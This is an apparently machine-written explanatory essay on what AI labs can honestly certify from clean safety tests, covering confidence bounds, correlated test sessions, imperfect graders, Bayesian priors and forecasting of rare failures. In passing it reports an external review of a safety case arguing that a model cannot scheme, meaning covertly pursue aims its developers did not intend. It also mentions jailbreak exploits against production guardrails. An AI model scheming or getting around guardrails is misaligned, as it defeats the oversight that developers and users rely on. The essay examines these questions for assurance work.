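# What a frontier AI lab can honestly certify about behavior on inputs it never tested

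## What a certificate claims and what a test shows

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, test each new system before they release it and publish some of the results. Customers and regulators read those results mainly to predict how the system will behave after release, on requests that nobody at the lab thought of. A certificate is a signed public statement of how the system will behave, under which conditions, and with what level of confidence. Writing one truthfully is hard because a lab can run thousands or perhaps millions of tests, while the system will receive billions of inputs, nearly all of them new.

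### Models, agents and the number of possible inputs

A language model is a program that continues a text. No programmer writes its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that such a model learns from examples in very large amounts of data. When the model makes mistakes, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, called weights. So there is no list of rules that shows what the model will do with a new input.

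The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Software then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The same input can therefore lead to a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next, so one harmless answer does not show that the input will always produce one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a published example. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts for its early model Claude 2, and on one of the four prompts that caused problems, only about half of the responses showed the problem. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behavior when the model answers it once.

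An agent is a language model that software has connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. The model's output triggers an action, the result becomes part of the next input, and the loop repeats until the task ends. A session is one complete run, from first instruction to last action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) identifies the important difference from earlier generative models as agents' ability to act, which directly affects their environment and the systems they connect to. Much of what an agent reads, such as web pages, files and error messages, also comes from people who don't know about the lab's test plan.

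No lab can test every input. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, or roughly two pages of English, because each position allows 10^5 choices. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^1000 inputs would remain. A lab that had run a billion tests every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^27.

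Engineers met this obstacle long before language models. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. At some tens of microseconds each, trying all 2^54 possible multiplications would take more than 10,000 years.

### Four statements that a clean test may seem to support

In an invented example, a lab plans to release an agent that will run a billion sessions a year. It has tested the agent on 10,000 sessions of 200 steps each, using 25 variants of each of 400 scenarios. The lab was looking for one harmful behavior, B, such as sending a customer's private data to an outside address. A grader, the person or program that decides whether an output shows B, checked every session and flagged none. The grader catches 80% of the cases in which B occurs.

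This is a clean test, one in which nobody observed the harmful behavior. The lab might now want to sign any of the following sentences:

- "Our grader flagged B in none of the 10,000 test sessions." This is a record of the test.
- "B occurs in at most a given share of sessions drawn from this source." This is a rate claim, and the share it names is a ceiling.
- "No input in this set leads the agent to B." This is a universal claim.
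- "The agent cannot do B." This is an inability claim.

An inability claim says that a model cannot produce a behavior, which implies the universal claim that it does not produce the behavior on any input in any set. If the universal claim is true of every input a source can produce, then the rate of the behavior on inputs from that source is zero. Neither implication holds in reverse, and the lab's only evidence is the record of its tests.

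When the grader misses one case in five, B may have happened during testing even if the grader never flagged it. The 10,000 sessions may also provide less information than 10,000 independent tests would, because 25 variants of one scenario resemble each other. The lab has not yet shown that it ran 10,000 trials in the statistical sense, meaning independent tests.

### Why a sample can bound a rate

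Testing 10,000 sessions out of 10^5000 possible ones can support a claim about the rate of B. Suppose that B occurs in 1% of the sessions that a source generates. The probability that one randomly drawn session does not contain B is then 0.99, and the probability that 500 independent draws all lack it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. This calculation does not depend on how many different sessions the source could have generated. A lab that sees 500 clean trials, with a grader that misses nothing, can conclude that either the rate is below 1% or it got a result that would occur less than once in a hundred such tests. The same multiplication gives the exact upper limit on the rate for any number of clean trials.

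People find this hard to believe. In *A Sample/Population Size Activity*, Smith (2004) asked 30 statistics students whether a reliable sample must cover at least 10% of the population, and 16 thought so. The students then drew random samples of various sizes from populations of 400, 1,000 and 10,000. Estimates from samples of 40 varied about equally in all three populations, and estimates from larger samples varied less. Afterwards only three students still believed the 10% rule. Population size matters when the sample includes a substantial part of the population, and it then makes the estimate more precise than the sample size alone would suggest.

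The calculation does require the lab to really draw at random from a source. The lab's ceiling applies to that source, the test distribution. Customers' sessions after release come from another source, the use distribution, and Kaur shows with a simple construction that a clean test alone puts no limit on the failure rate there. Suppose the system fails only on a group of inputs that the test almost never generates but users send almost all the time. The test comes out clean, and nearly every real use goes wrong. Nobody expects a case so extreme, but ruling it out takes a linking assumption, a further premise that connects results on the test distribution to behavior on the use distribution. This assumption can't be taken for granted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict real-world usefulness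 or risk.

### Why a sample cannot support "never" or "cannot"

Random testing cannot establish a universal claim over an input space this large. Suppose that 10^4900 of the 10^5000 inputs lead to B. They make up only 10^-100 of the inputs, so 10,000 uniform random draws would hit one with a probability of about 10^-96. A clean result is therefore almost equally likely whether 10^4900 inputs fail or none do. Dijkstra observed more generally that software testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

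A lab can settle a universal claim about a small set of inputs by testing every one, provided the system always gives the same output to the same input. If the model samples tokens at random, testing each input once is not enough, because an input may have passed by luck. Random sampling also makes "never" hard to define. A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every token some positive probability, so any output is possible in principle. A sensible universal claim therefore has to fix the sampling procedure or state an elicitation probability that no input in the set exceeds.

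Ordinary users do not need the universal claim if failures are as rare as 10^-100, because the inputs they encounter are more or less those the source generates at random. Attackers search for the failing inputs, and a failure rate measured on random draws is a poor guide to what they will find. In one large competition that Casper and Mindermann cite, participants found over 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 production AI systems. Casper and Mindermann treat the worst behavior found in an assessment as typically only a lower bound on the worst the system can do, and they judge that established evaluation methods cannot provide high-confidence assurance about worst cases.

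Inability claims require still more evidence, because they cover every way of bringing out a behavior (elicitation), including better instructions, added tools and, if the claim has no stated limits, further training. Kaur weighs the evidence by comparing how probable a result is if the model has the ability with how probable it is if the model lacks it. If harmful outputs are rare among the test prompts, a clean test is almost equally probable in both cases, so it barely changes the odds. But if the procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a harmful output that testers can reproduce multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 100.

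Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clarity and noted that it depends heavily on behavioral tests, which measured the model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation on proxy tasks. Concluding from these tests that the model cannot cause severe harm requires assuming that severe harm takes top human-level stealth, and the reviewers found counterexamples. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, with no stealth involved. Even a perfect measurement of the model's stealth would therefore not have shown that it cannot cause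 severe harm.

### Induction, and what a statistical bound assumes in its place

David Hume published the underlying philosophical problem in 1739, and Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs it as a dilemma. Inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones relies on the principle that "instances, of which we have had no experience, must resemble those" already experienced. Logic alone cannot establish this principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. The next loaf of bread could, for example, poison the person who eats it. Experience cannot establish the principle either, because every argument from past experience to future cases already assumes it. Hume denied that a chain of reasoning supports such inferences, though not that people make them or do well by them. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has answered him.

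A statistical bound does not answer Hume, because it only replaces the assumption that the future resembles the past with a narrower one, that the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, like balls drawn from an urn and put back. A weaker assumption, exchangeability, requires only that the order of the observations does not affect their probability. Henderson reports a persistent worry that such assumptions, though suited to urns, fit much of the rest of the world badly.

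A lab is in an unusual position here because it can create the population it samples from. If a random number generator picks the test sessions, the sample is random by construction, and the bound extends to all the sessions that the generator could have picked but did not. The lab has then learned something about inputs that nobody tested, provided that it leaves the model, its tools and its settings unchanged. The generator does not produce the sessions of next year's customers, so applying the bound to them requires the linking assumption. This is Hume's principle in a form specific enough that the lab can look for evidence about it.

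A 95% upper confidence bound is calculated by a procedure that puts the bound below the true rate in at most 5% of repeated tests. Henderson relays the philosopher Ian Hacking's distinction between a procedure that is "usually right" and a conclusion that is "credible on each occasion of use". The 95% describes the procedure, but it can be misread as the probability that this agent's rate lies under this particular bound. To state that probability, the lab would also need a view of how probable the various rates were before the test.

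### What makes a certificate honest

A certificate is honest if the evidence supports its claim as the reader will understand it, and if it states its assumptions and confidence level alongside that claim. This standard is separate from any legal duty to disclose. An honest certificate at 95% confidence will sometimes be wrong. Conversely, a lab that certifies "the agent cannot do B" after a test that found no instance of B has overstated its evidence, even if the agent never does B.

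The reader's understanding matters because the weakest of the four sentences is often the most misleading. "Our grader flagged B in none of 10,000 test sessions" is true in the example, but many customers will take it to mean that the agent never does B, or does it too rarely to matter. If B occurred in one session in a million, a year's billion sessions would contain about 1,000 cases, yet a test of 10,000 independent sessions would find none about 99% of the time, even with a perfect grader. Kaur therefore asks labs to publish the claim that a test supports, such as a ceiling on the rate, instead of reporting only that no harmful outputs appeared.

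A certificate also fails the standard if its terms are undefined, because each reader fills them in differently. In the Google DeepMind case, the reviewers found no definition of "severe harm" and had to adopt their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers asked how long the claim would stay valid, since developers keep working to strengthen some of the abilities the model is claimed to lack. In the invented example, an honest lab would have to define B, the agent and the period the certificate covers.

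A lab can support a claim about untested inputs in three main ways. The first is sampling, in which the lab draws inputs at random from a source and infers a rate for that source. The second is proof, which uses a system's internal structure to derive a property for every input in a set. Dijkstra recommended proof after he gave up on testing the multiplier from outside. The third is structured argument, which combines different kinds of evidence into a case that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how industries such as aviation and nuclear power already do this. The lab in the example has so far only sampled, and it has not yet worked out what it can infer from its 10,000 clean sessions.

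## Bounding the failure rate after a clean test

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose for now that the lab's 10,000 sessions are independent draws from one source and that its grader misses nothing. If B occurs at rate p, then, as in the earlier calculation with 500 trials, all n sessions are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean test would have had a probability of exactly 5%:

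(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who were claiming zero mortality in new endoscopic operations, and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients.

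The lab's ceiling is therefore about 3 in 10,000. In a billion sessions a year, that still allows up to 300,000 sessions with B. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. To bring the ceiling down to one expected case a year, the lab would need about three billion clean trials, three times the number of sessions its customers run in a year. Going from 95% to 99% confidence changes the 3 in the formula to 4.6, which requires about 50% more trials, while a ceiling ten times lower requires ten times as many.

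If the test finds some failures, the lab can use the exact Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the failure rate at which the test would have a 5% chance of producing that many failures or fewer. One failure in 10,000 trials gives a ceiling of 4.7 in 10,000, and two give 6.3 in 10,000. With no failures, the bound reduces to the formula above. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on language models as graders, gives a short proof that the method works. The ceiling falls below the true rate only when the true rate would produce a failure count that low less than 5% of the time. So at most 5% of tests give a false ceiling, whatever the true rate is.

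The same method also gives a lower bound, but that bound is always zero when the sample contains no harmful outputs, as it was for a sample in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026).

Labs usually test for several harmful behaviors at once. If the same 10,000 sessions are clean for all ten behaviors a lab tests, it can count "any of the ten" as one kind of failure, and the ceiling for all of them together is 3 in 10,000, the same as for each behavior alone. Adding the ten separate ceilings would give 30 in 10,000, which is needlessly high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds this way compounds their pessimism.

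These calculations need the number of failures and the number of trials. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one result that gave both for a harm rate. A bare "0%" may not mean zero failures, since 4 in 1,000 also rounds to 0%. Published zeros also count different kinds of trials. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one such result from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's denominator was the number of tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Repeated runs of one task measure the elicitation probability for that task but provide little evidence about the rate across tasks.

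### How far a clean test moves the odds

A lab can compute an upper bound on the failure rate after any clean test, however small, but a clean result may be weak evidence against rare failures. Kaur considers a model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench. The model has a 59% chance (0.999^520) of passing without a failure.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. Kaur compares a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 with one that fails half as often. The first has a 59% chance of passing the test cleanly and the second has a 77% chance, so the ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. Someone who thought the two models equally likely before the test should now give the worse one a probability of 44% instead of 50%.

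The table shows how many independent clean trials Kaur's main claims require. The rate at the top of each column is the worse model's failure rate, and the better model's is half that.

| Claim after a clean test | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worse model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds on the worse model fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
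| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur works at APIsec, a security vendor that might have an interest in finding standard benchmarks inadequate. But the figures follow from two short formulas, and recalculating them gives the same values. They are not all discouraging, since AdvBench is large enough for a tenfold shift at a rate of 1 in 100. With 10,000 independent sessions, the lab in the example could make every claim in the 1 in 1,000 column but none in the 1 in 10,000 column.

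The row a regulator should ask for depends on the stakes. Kaur describes a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. This regulator should approve the release only if those odds fall at least a hundredfold.

In one of Kaur's comparisons, at a rate of 1 in 100 with 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results favor the better model, because the worse model would fail about five times in such a test and the better one between two and three times. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that a clean result could outweigh a failure. At 1 in 1,000, a single failure favors the worse model, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result is for the better one.

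Kaur also calculates where clean benchmarks stop being useful. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds that a model is the worse of two candidates if the worse one's failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Using a million prompts would lower that cut-off tenfold, and comparing the worse model with one that never fails would halve it. Because the cut-off falls only in proportion to the number of prompts, a lab worried about one failure in a billion gains little from a somewhat larger benchmark.

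A better test can help more than a longer one. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold after one campaign. By Kaur's calculation, a passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team would succeed against 90% of both kinds, its failure is no evidence either way. The lab therefore has to know both success rates, and measuring the rate for unsafe models requires a positive control, a model known to have the ability in question. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt responds to the last answer and so the prompts aren't independent tests.

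### When test sessions resemble each other

The lab's 10,000 sessions are 25 variants of each of 400 scenarios, so they provide less information than 10,000 independent sessions would. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a scenario. The correlation is 0 if variants of the same scenario are no more alike in outcome than any others, and 1 if they always pass or fail together.

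With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 10,000 sessions are then equivalent to about 2,940 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 3 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 1,000, or a million sessions a year. Kaur cautions that this is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing zero failures. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate and those rates follow a beta distribution. With the same ρ, that model gives a ceiling of about 6 in 10,000. The design-effect method is more cautious here, but by less than a factor of two.

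A larger problem is that the lab does not know the correlation ρ. It would normally estimate ρ by checking whether failures cluster in a few scenarios, but a clean test has no failures to check. The lab could use a value from an earlier agent or a more common behavior if it can argue that the value carries over. Otherwise, it can assume the worst case. The chance that all 25 variants of a scenario pass cannot exceed the chance that the first one passes, which is 1 − p. If the lab drew the 400 scenarios independently, the chance of a clean test therefore cannot exceed (1 − p)^400, however strongly the variants resemble each other. The lab then has the equivalent of at least 400 independent trials, which gives a ceiling of 0.75% on the failure rate, or 7.5 million sessions a year.

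The optimistic and worst-case upper bounds can be far apart. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested a program that screens genome-editing plans and should let legitimate research through. The program refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which gives an upper bound of 1.03% on its rate of wrongful refusals if the plans are independent. But the plans came from three templates, and 280 of them differed only in the name of one gene. If each template counts as one trial, the upper bound is 63.2%. The paper reports both bounds and claims no guarantee for real use.

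Even mild correlation between failures matters when the claim is strict. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. A lab that can still change its plans can remedy this by running one variant of each of 10,000 scenarios instead of 25 variants of each of 400. Inventing realistic scenarios takes more work than rewording them, which is presumably why many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts.

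### Graders that miss cases

If the true failure rate is p and the grader catches a share s of failures, it flags sessions at a rate of s × p. A test without flags puts a ceiling on that product, so the lab has to divide the ceiling by s to bound p itself. At s = 0.8, a ceiling of 3 in 10,000 becomes 3.7 in 10,000. The correction is small here, but it becomes very large when the grader misses most failures.

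| Assumption about the 10,000 sessions | Ceiling with a perfect grader | Ceiling if the grader catches 80% | Sessions with B allowed per year, 80% grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3.0 in 10,000 | 3.7 in 10,000 | 370,000 |
| Correlation of 0.1 within scenarios | 1.0 in 1,000 | 1.3 in 1,000 | 1.3 million |
| Each scenario counts once | 7.5 in 1,000 | 9.3 in 1,000 | 9.3 million |

The 80% is also an estimate. If the lab tested its grader on 100 known cases of B and the grader caught 80, the 95% lower bound on its true catch rate is only about 72%. Using 72% raises the ceiling on the failure rate further, and because either bound may be wrong, the lab can claim only 90% confidence in the result. It could regain 95% by calculating each bound at 97.5% confidence.

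The known cases also have to resemble the ones that would occur in testing. A grader might catch every email that contains a customer's name and miss every upload of the same data in a compressed file. Its average catch rate would then depend on the mix of cases the lab tried it on, and no number of clean sessions would bound how often the compressed uploads occur.

Language models now do much of this grading, and some do it poorly on unfamiliar material. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues asked five models to identify harmless stand-ins for toxin sequences. Three caught between 1% and 5% of the stand-ins on which they gave a verdict. If a grader catches 1% of failures, 10,000 independent sessions without a flag would support a ceiling no lower than 3% on the failure rate.

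### Repairing the agent and testing again

Suppose the grader does find a case of B. The lab retrains the agent, runs another 10,000 sessions, finds nothing, and wants to certify a failure rate of at most 3 in 10,000. It can do so after a single retest on newly drawn sessions, since the retrained agent is a new system with its own test. It can't reuse the old sessions, because it may have trained the agent on the inputs that exposed the fault.

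Repeated attempts weaken the claim even if every test uses new sessions. If the repairs achieve nothing and the true failure rate stays at 3 in 10,000, each test of 10,000 sessions still comes out clean by luck about 5% of the time. Over ten attempts, the lab has a 40% chance of at least one clean result. If it publishes only that result, its claim of 95% confidence is false. The lab can avoid this by fixing the maximum number of attempts beforehand and dividing the 5% allowed error among them. With ten attempts at 0.5% each, a clean test supports a ceiling of 5.3 failures in 10,000 sessions.

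Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue against assuming that a repair is an improvement and counting the clean sessions that came before it. A repair can introduce a new fault, and they put no upper limit on the resulting loss of reliability. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

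Other researchers recommend counting a failure in the old version as evidence about the repaired one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an example based on a 1997 method. An assessor wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 requests correctly, and starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. If no failure occurs, this takes 4,602 successful requests. After one failure and a repair, the assessor assumes that the repair changed nothing, and the required total rises to 9,229 requests. If the failure came early, that is almost twice as much testing as starting again from zero. Such caution seems at least as justified for an AI agent, because retraining changes many weights at once and can affect behavior unrelated to the fault.

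### Very low failure rates

Engineers of safety-critical software ran into these limits decades ago. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per 10^9 hours of flight. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check such a requirement by running the software (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). A system that fails with probability 10^-9 on a ten-hour mission runs for about 10^10 hours between failures on average, so observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

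Butler and Finelli also examined whether a record of successive repairs could shorten the wait. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but just finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

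The exception is a system that works slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives 16 days of testing. AI labs are closer to this case than aircraft makers are, because they can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, but cost is then the obstacle. To bring the example down to one expected case a year, a lab would need three billion clean sessions, which contain 600 billion steps. At an assumed ten cents per session, they would cost $300 million, and the lab would have to pay again for each new version of the agent.

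Some regulators refused to rely on such claims. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that barred anyone from assuming that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate protection systems. Aviation regulators instead certified software by good development practice, without a numerical target for software errors.

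### What prior evidence can add

A lab usually knows something about its agent before the test, but the bounds above don't use that knowledge. Bayesian statistics can include it. The lab states a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the test results.

If the lab treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n clean trials the probability that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean sessions, the next 10,000 have a 50% chance of all being clean, and the next billion have a chance of about 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini likewise find that a system that has run for t hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another t hours without one.

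A prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely is hardly a neutral description of what a lab believes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for informative priors, partly because different "uninformative" priors lead to conflicting results. After a clean test, the flat prior above gives almost the same ceiling as the rule of three, 3/n, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 1.9/n. The paper advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and that one should use everything one knows.

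Littlewood and Strigini accept the principle but show how heavily the conclusion depends on the prior. They ask what an observer must have believed in order to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In their examples, the observer had to give it a 46% to 50% chance before the test began, so the test added almost nothing to the observer's confidence.

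Conservative Bayesian inference tries to limit the damage from unjustified beliefs. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example a 95% probability that the software has no faults. The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and reports the least favorable result. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, an assessor who is 95% confident that conventional software has no faults is justified, after n hours without failure, in expecting about 10n more.

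Salako and Muhammad's formula for this kind of prior can be used to work out how much the test contributes. If the assessor starts with 95% confidence that the software is fault-free and sees n clean trials, the probability that the next 10n are clean is at least 96.4%. The prior alone guaranteed 95%, since fault-free software never fails. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, the figure after the same test is about 60%. In the example, a year of use is 100,000 times as long as the test, so the guaranteed probability of a year without B is practically equal to the prior probability that the agent never does B, and a 95% figure in the certificate would reflect what the lab believed before testing.

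So the prior needs its own evidence. Salako and Muhammad mention long successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code, and the quality of the development process. A good record alone justifies only limited confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for someone with no other information, n successes in n earlier projects justify a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed. A lab whose last eight agents all met the target could claim a 90% probability that its next agent will too, if it could tell that the earlier agents met the target and that the new one is the same kind of system.

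Bloomfield and Rushby think AI lacks the strongest source of prior confidence, which in conventional software is the engineers' knowledge of what each part does, why the design avoids dangerous states, and how the code implements the design. A trained model's inner workings come from experiment on examples, and nobody understands them that well. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to put simpler, well-understood safeguards around the model. Better tools for examining models may weaken this objection, but a lab that relies on them has to show how much confidence they justify. It is also hard to argue that a model that samples its output at random is "fault-free" or will "never" fail, so the lab would have to argue for a very low failure rate instead of zero.

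If the assessor has stated only a probability that the software is fault-free, a single failure shows that it has a fault, and the least favorable remaining prior allows it to fail nearly always. Salako and Muhammad find that the guaranteed probability of future success then drops to zero, no matter how many successes came before. To avoid this, the assessor needs further evidence that the software would be very reliable even if it had faults.

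Where the prior is sound, a lab can also extend its claim in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an aircraft maker might first justify confidence for the few aircraft and flying hours of the first year, then use that year's clean record to support the next. An AI lab could release its agent to a small group and enlarge the group as clean sessions accumulate. The early users would carry more of the risk, and the lab would have to detect failures as they happened. It would also have to leave the agent unchanged, or show that each update did no harm, because the record is direct evidence only about the version that produced it.

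## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the test

The ceilings in the last section use only whether the grader flagged each session. For a model that samples its answers at random, this throws away a lot of information. Two inputs can both pass a test even if one leads to harm in one answer out of a hundred and the other in one out of a trillion. A lab can tell them apart by estimating each input's elicitation probability. It can then use the inputs that came close to failing to forecast how likely the worst inputs in a much larger set are to cause harm.

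The failure rate is the average elicitation probability over the inputs that a source generates. If a model answers each of n inputs once, and their elicitation probabilities are p₁, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a million inputs with an elicitation probability of one in a million each, that chance is 63%.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

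*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. It uses 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as a request for help with a phishing email, without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). For each request, it compares one greedy answer, in which the software always picks the most probable token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

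| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

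An automated grader judged all these answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. A lab repeating the experiment should therefore have people check the flagged answers. The five models are also small ones that anyone can download, so the percentages do not carry over to frontier systems.

### A straight line through the highest scores

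Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper from Anthropic, proposed a way to extrapolate from tested inputs to riskier ones that the test did not include. It has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test inputs.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. It is −2.63 for p = 10^-6, −2.22 for p = 10^-4 and 0.37 for p = 0.5.
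3. Take the ten highest scores. About i/(m + 1) of all inputs should score at least as high as the i-th highest. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line by least squares.
4. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one input in a million, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

Write S(ψ) for the share of inputs that score above ψ. The fitted line is then

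ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Let Q(n) be the score that one input in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −ln n = a·Q(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, with p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Jones and colleagues print this formula with −b instead of +b. The minus sign is presumably a misprint, because it does not follow from their previous step and the formula would not reproduce the points that determined the line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the plus sign.

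Under the formula, the exponent of p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that one input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, so the forecast is made by dividing it by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase in n.

| One input in | Exponent (−log₁₀ p) | Elicitation probability |
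|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.35 | 45% |

With the misprinted sign, the one-in-a-million figure would be 99.7% instead of 6.5%.

The lab in the example could treat a session's starting situation (the instructions, files and settings) as the input. If it drew 1,000 starting situations independently and obtained the two measured values above, the line would imply an average of 1.3 failures per million sessions, or about 1,300 sessions with B in a year. That is compatible with the lab's clean test and far below the rule of three's ceiling of 300,000. But about nine tenths of the 1,300 come from situations rarer than one in 1,000, where the lab has only the extrapolated line.

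The forecast is also sensitive to the measurements. If the one-in-100 probability were 10^-5 instead of 10^-6, the one-in-a-million forecast would fall from 6.5% to 0.9%. At 10^-7, it would rise to 18%. A lower measured risk on the more common inputs raises the forecast here because the risk then appears to climb faster as inputs get rarer.

The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard forms. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues expect elicitation scores to be of this type partly by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls regularly as developers use more computing power to train it. This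 is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't prove that the line continues. The formula also makes the forecast probability approach 1 as n grows, so no result from this method could support the claim that every input has a low elicitation probability.

### How accurate the forecasts were

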